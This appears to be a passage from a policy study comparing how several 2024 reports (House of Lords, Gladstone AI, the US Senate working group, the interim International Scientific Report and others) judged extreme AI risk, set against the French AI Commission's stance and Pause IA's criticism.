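In a report on large language models published on 2 February 2024, the British House of Lords committee on communications and digital policy concluded that existential risk was almost certain not to materialise within three years, and very unlikely to do so within ten. It thought the British government had become too preoccupied with extreme risks and might miss the economic benefits of AI. The Commission would have agreed with most of this. But the Lords gave their estimates a time limit. Unlike the Commission, they also called for a description of how a catastrophe might come about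 and what the warning signs would be, and made this an immediate priority for the AI Safety Institute.

A report by Gladstone AI, a small American company, was at the other extreme. The US State Department had paid $250,000 for it, and *Time* magazine revealed it on 11 March 2024, two days before the Commission finished. After speaking to more than 200 people, Gladstone warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It wanted Congress to ban training above a certain amount of computing power and suggested a threshold just above what the leading models of the time had needed. It also wanted the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, a practice the Commission thought posed no significant extra risk.

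The State Department funded the document, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the American government. Its evidence was uneven. Some employees of AI laboratories privately estimated a 4% to 20% chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects in 2024 alone. According to the document, these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which is weak evidence against the 20% estimate but does not refute the 4% one. Greg Allen, a Washington analyst, told *Time* that the government was very unlikely to adopt the proposed ban, and the government did not adopt it.

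The US Senate's bipartisan AI working group took a middle position in its policy roadmap of May 2024. Like the Commission, the senators wanted much more public money for AI, at least $32 billion a year outside defence. They also asked congressional committees to work out how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be, without claiming to know the answer themselves.

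The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* followed on 17 May 2024. Bengio chaired it, 75 experts contributed, and its advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Like the Commission, it concluded that existing general-purpose AI posed no significant risk of loss of control, because its abilities were too limited. It also gave three reasons why this might change: companies were trying to build more autonomous agents, commercial pressure could lead people to hand them more decisions, and researchers lacked reliable ways to make AI systems behave as intended.

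According to the interim report, the experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

| Document | Month in 2024 | View of extreme risk | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee | February | Very unlikely within ten years | Study routes to catastrophe and warning signs |
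| Gladstone AI | March | Possibly extinction-level | Limit computing power for training |
| French AI Commission | March | Hypothetical | Vigilance, evaluation, a world organisation |
| US Senate working group | May | Not yet known | Assess the likelihood and size of the risk |
| Interim scientific report | May | Experts disagree | None, since it left policy to governments |
| OPECST | November | Uncertain, with "irrational" fears | UN governance, less focus on risk alone |

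Pause IA's case is strongest in the comparison with the interim scientific report, which was meant to describe what experts thought rather than to promote a national strategy. It is weaker with the Gladstone report, which expressed a view few governments shared. The Lords are perhaps the most useful comparison, because they wanted growth as much as the Commission did and were nearly as unworried about extinction.

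The Commission could not have used the interim report, which appeared two months after its own, and it had no time to respond to Gladstone. But the Lords' report had been public for almost six weeks, and scientists had disagreed publicly since the previous spring. The Commission could have reported that disagreement without doing new research or changing any of its 25 recommendations.
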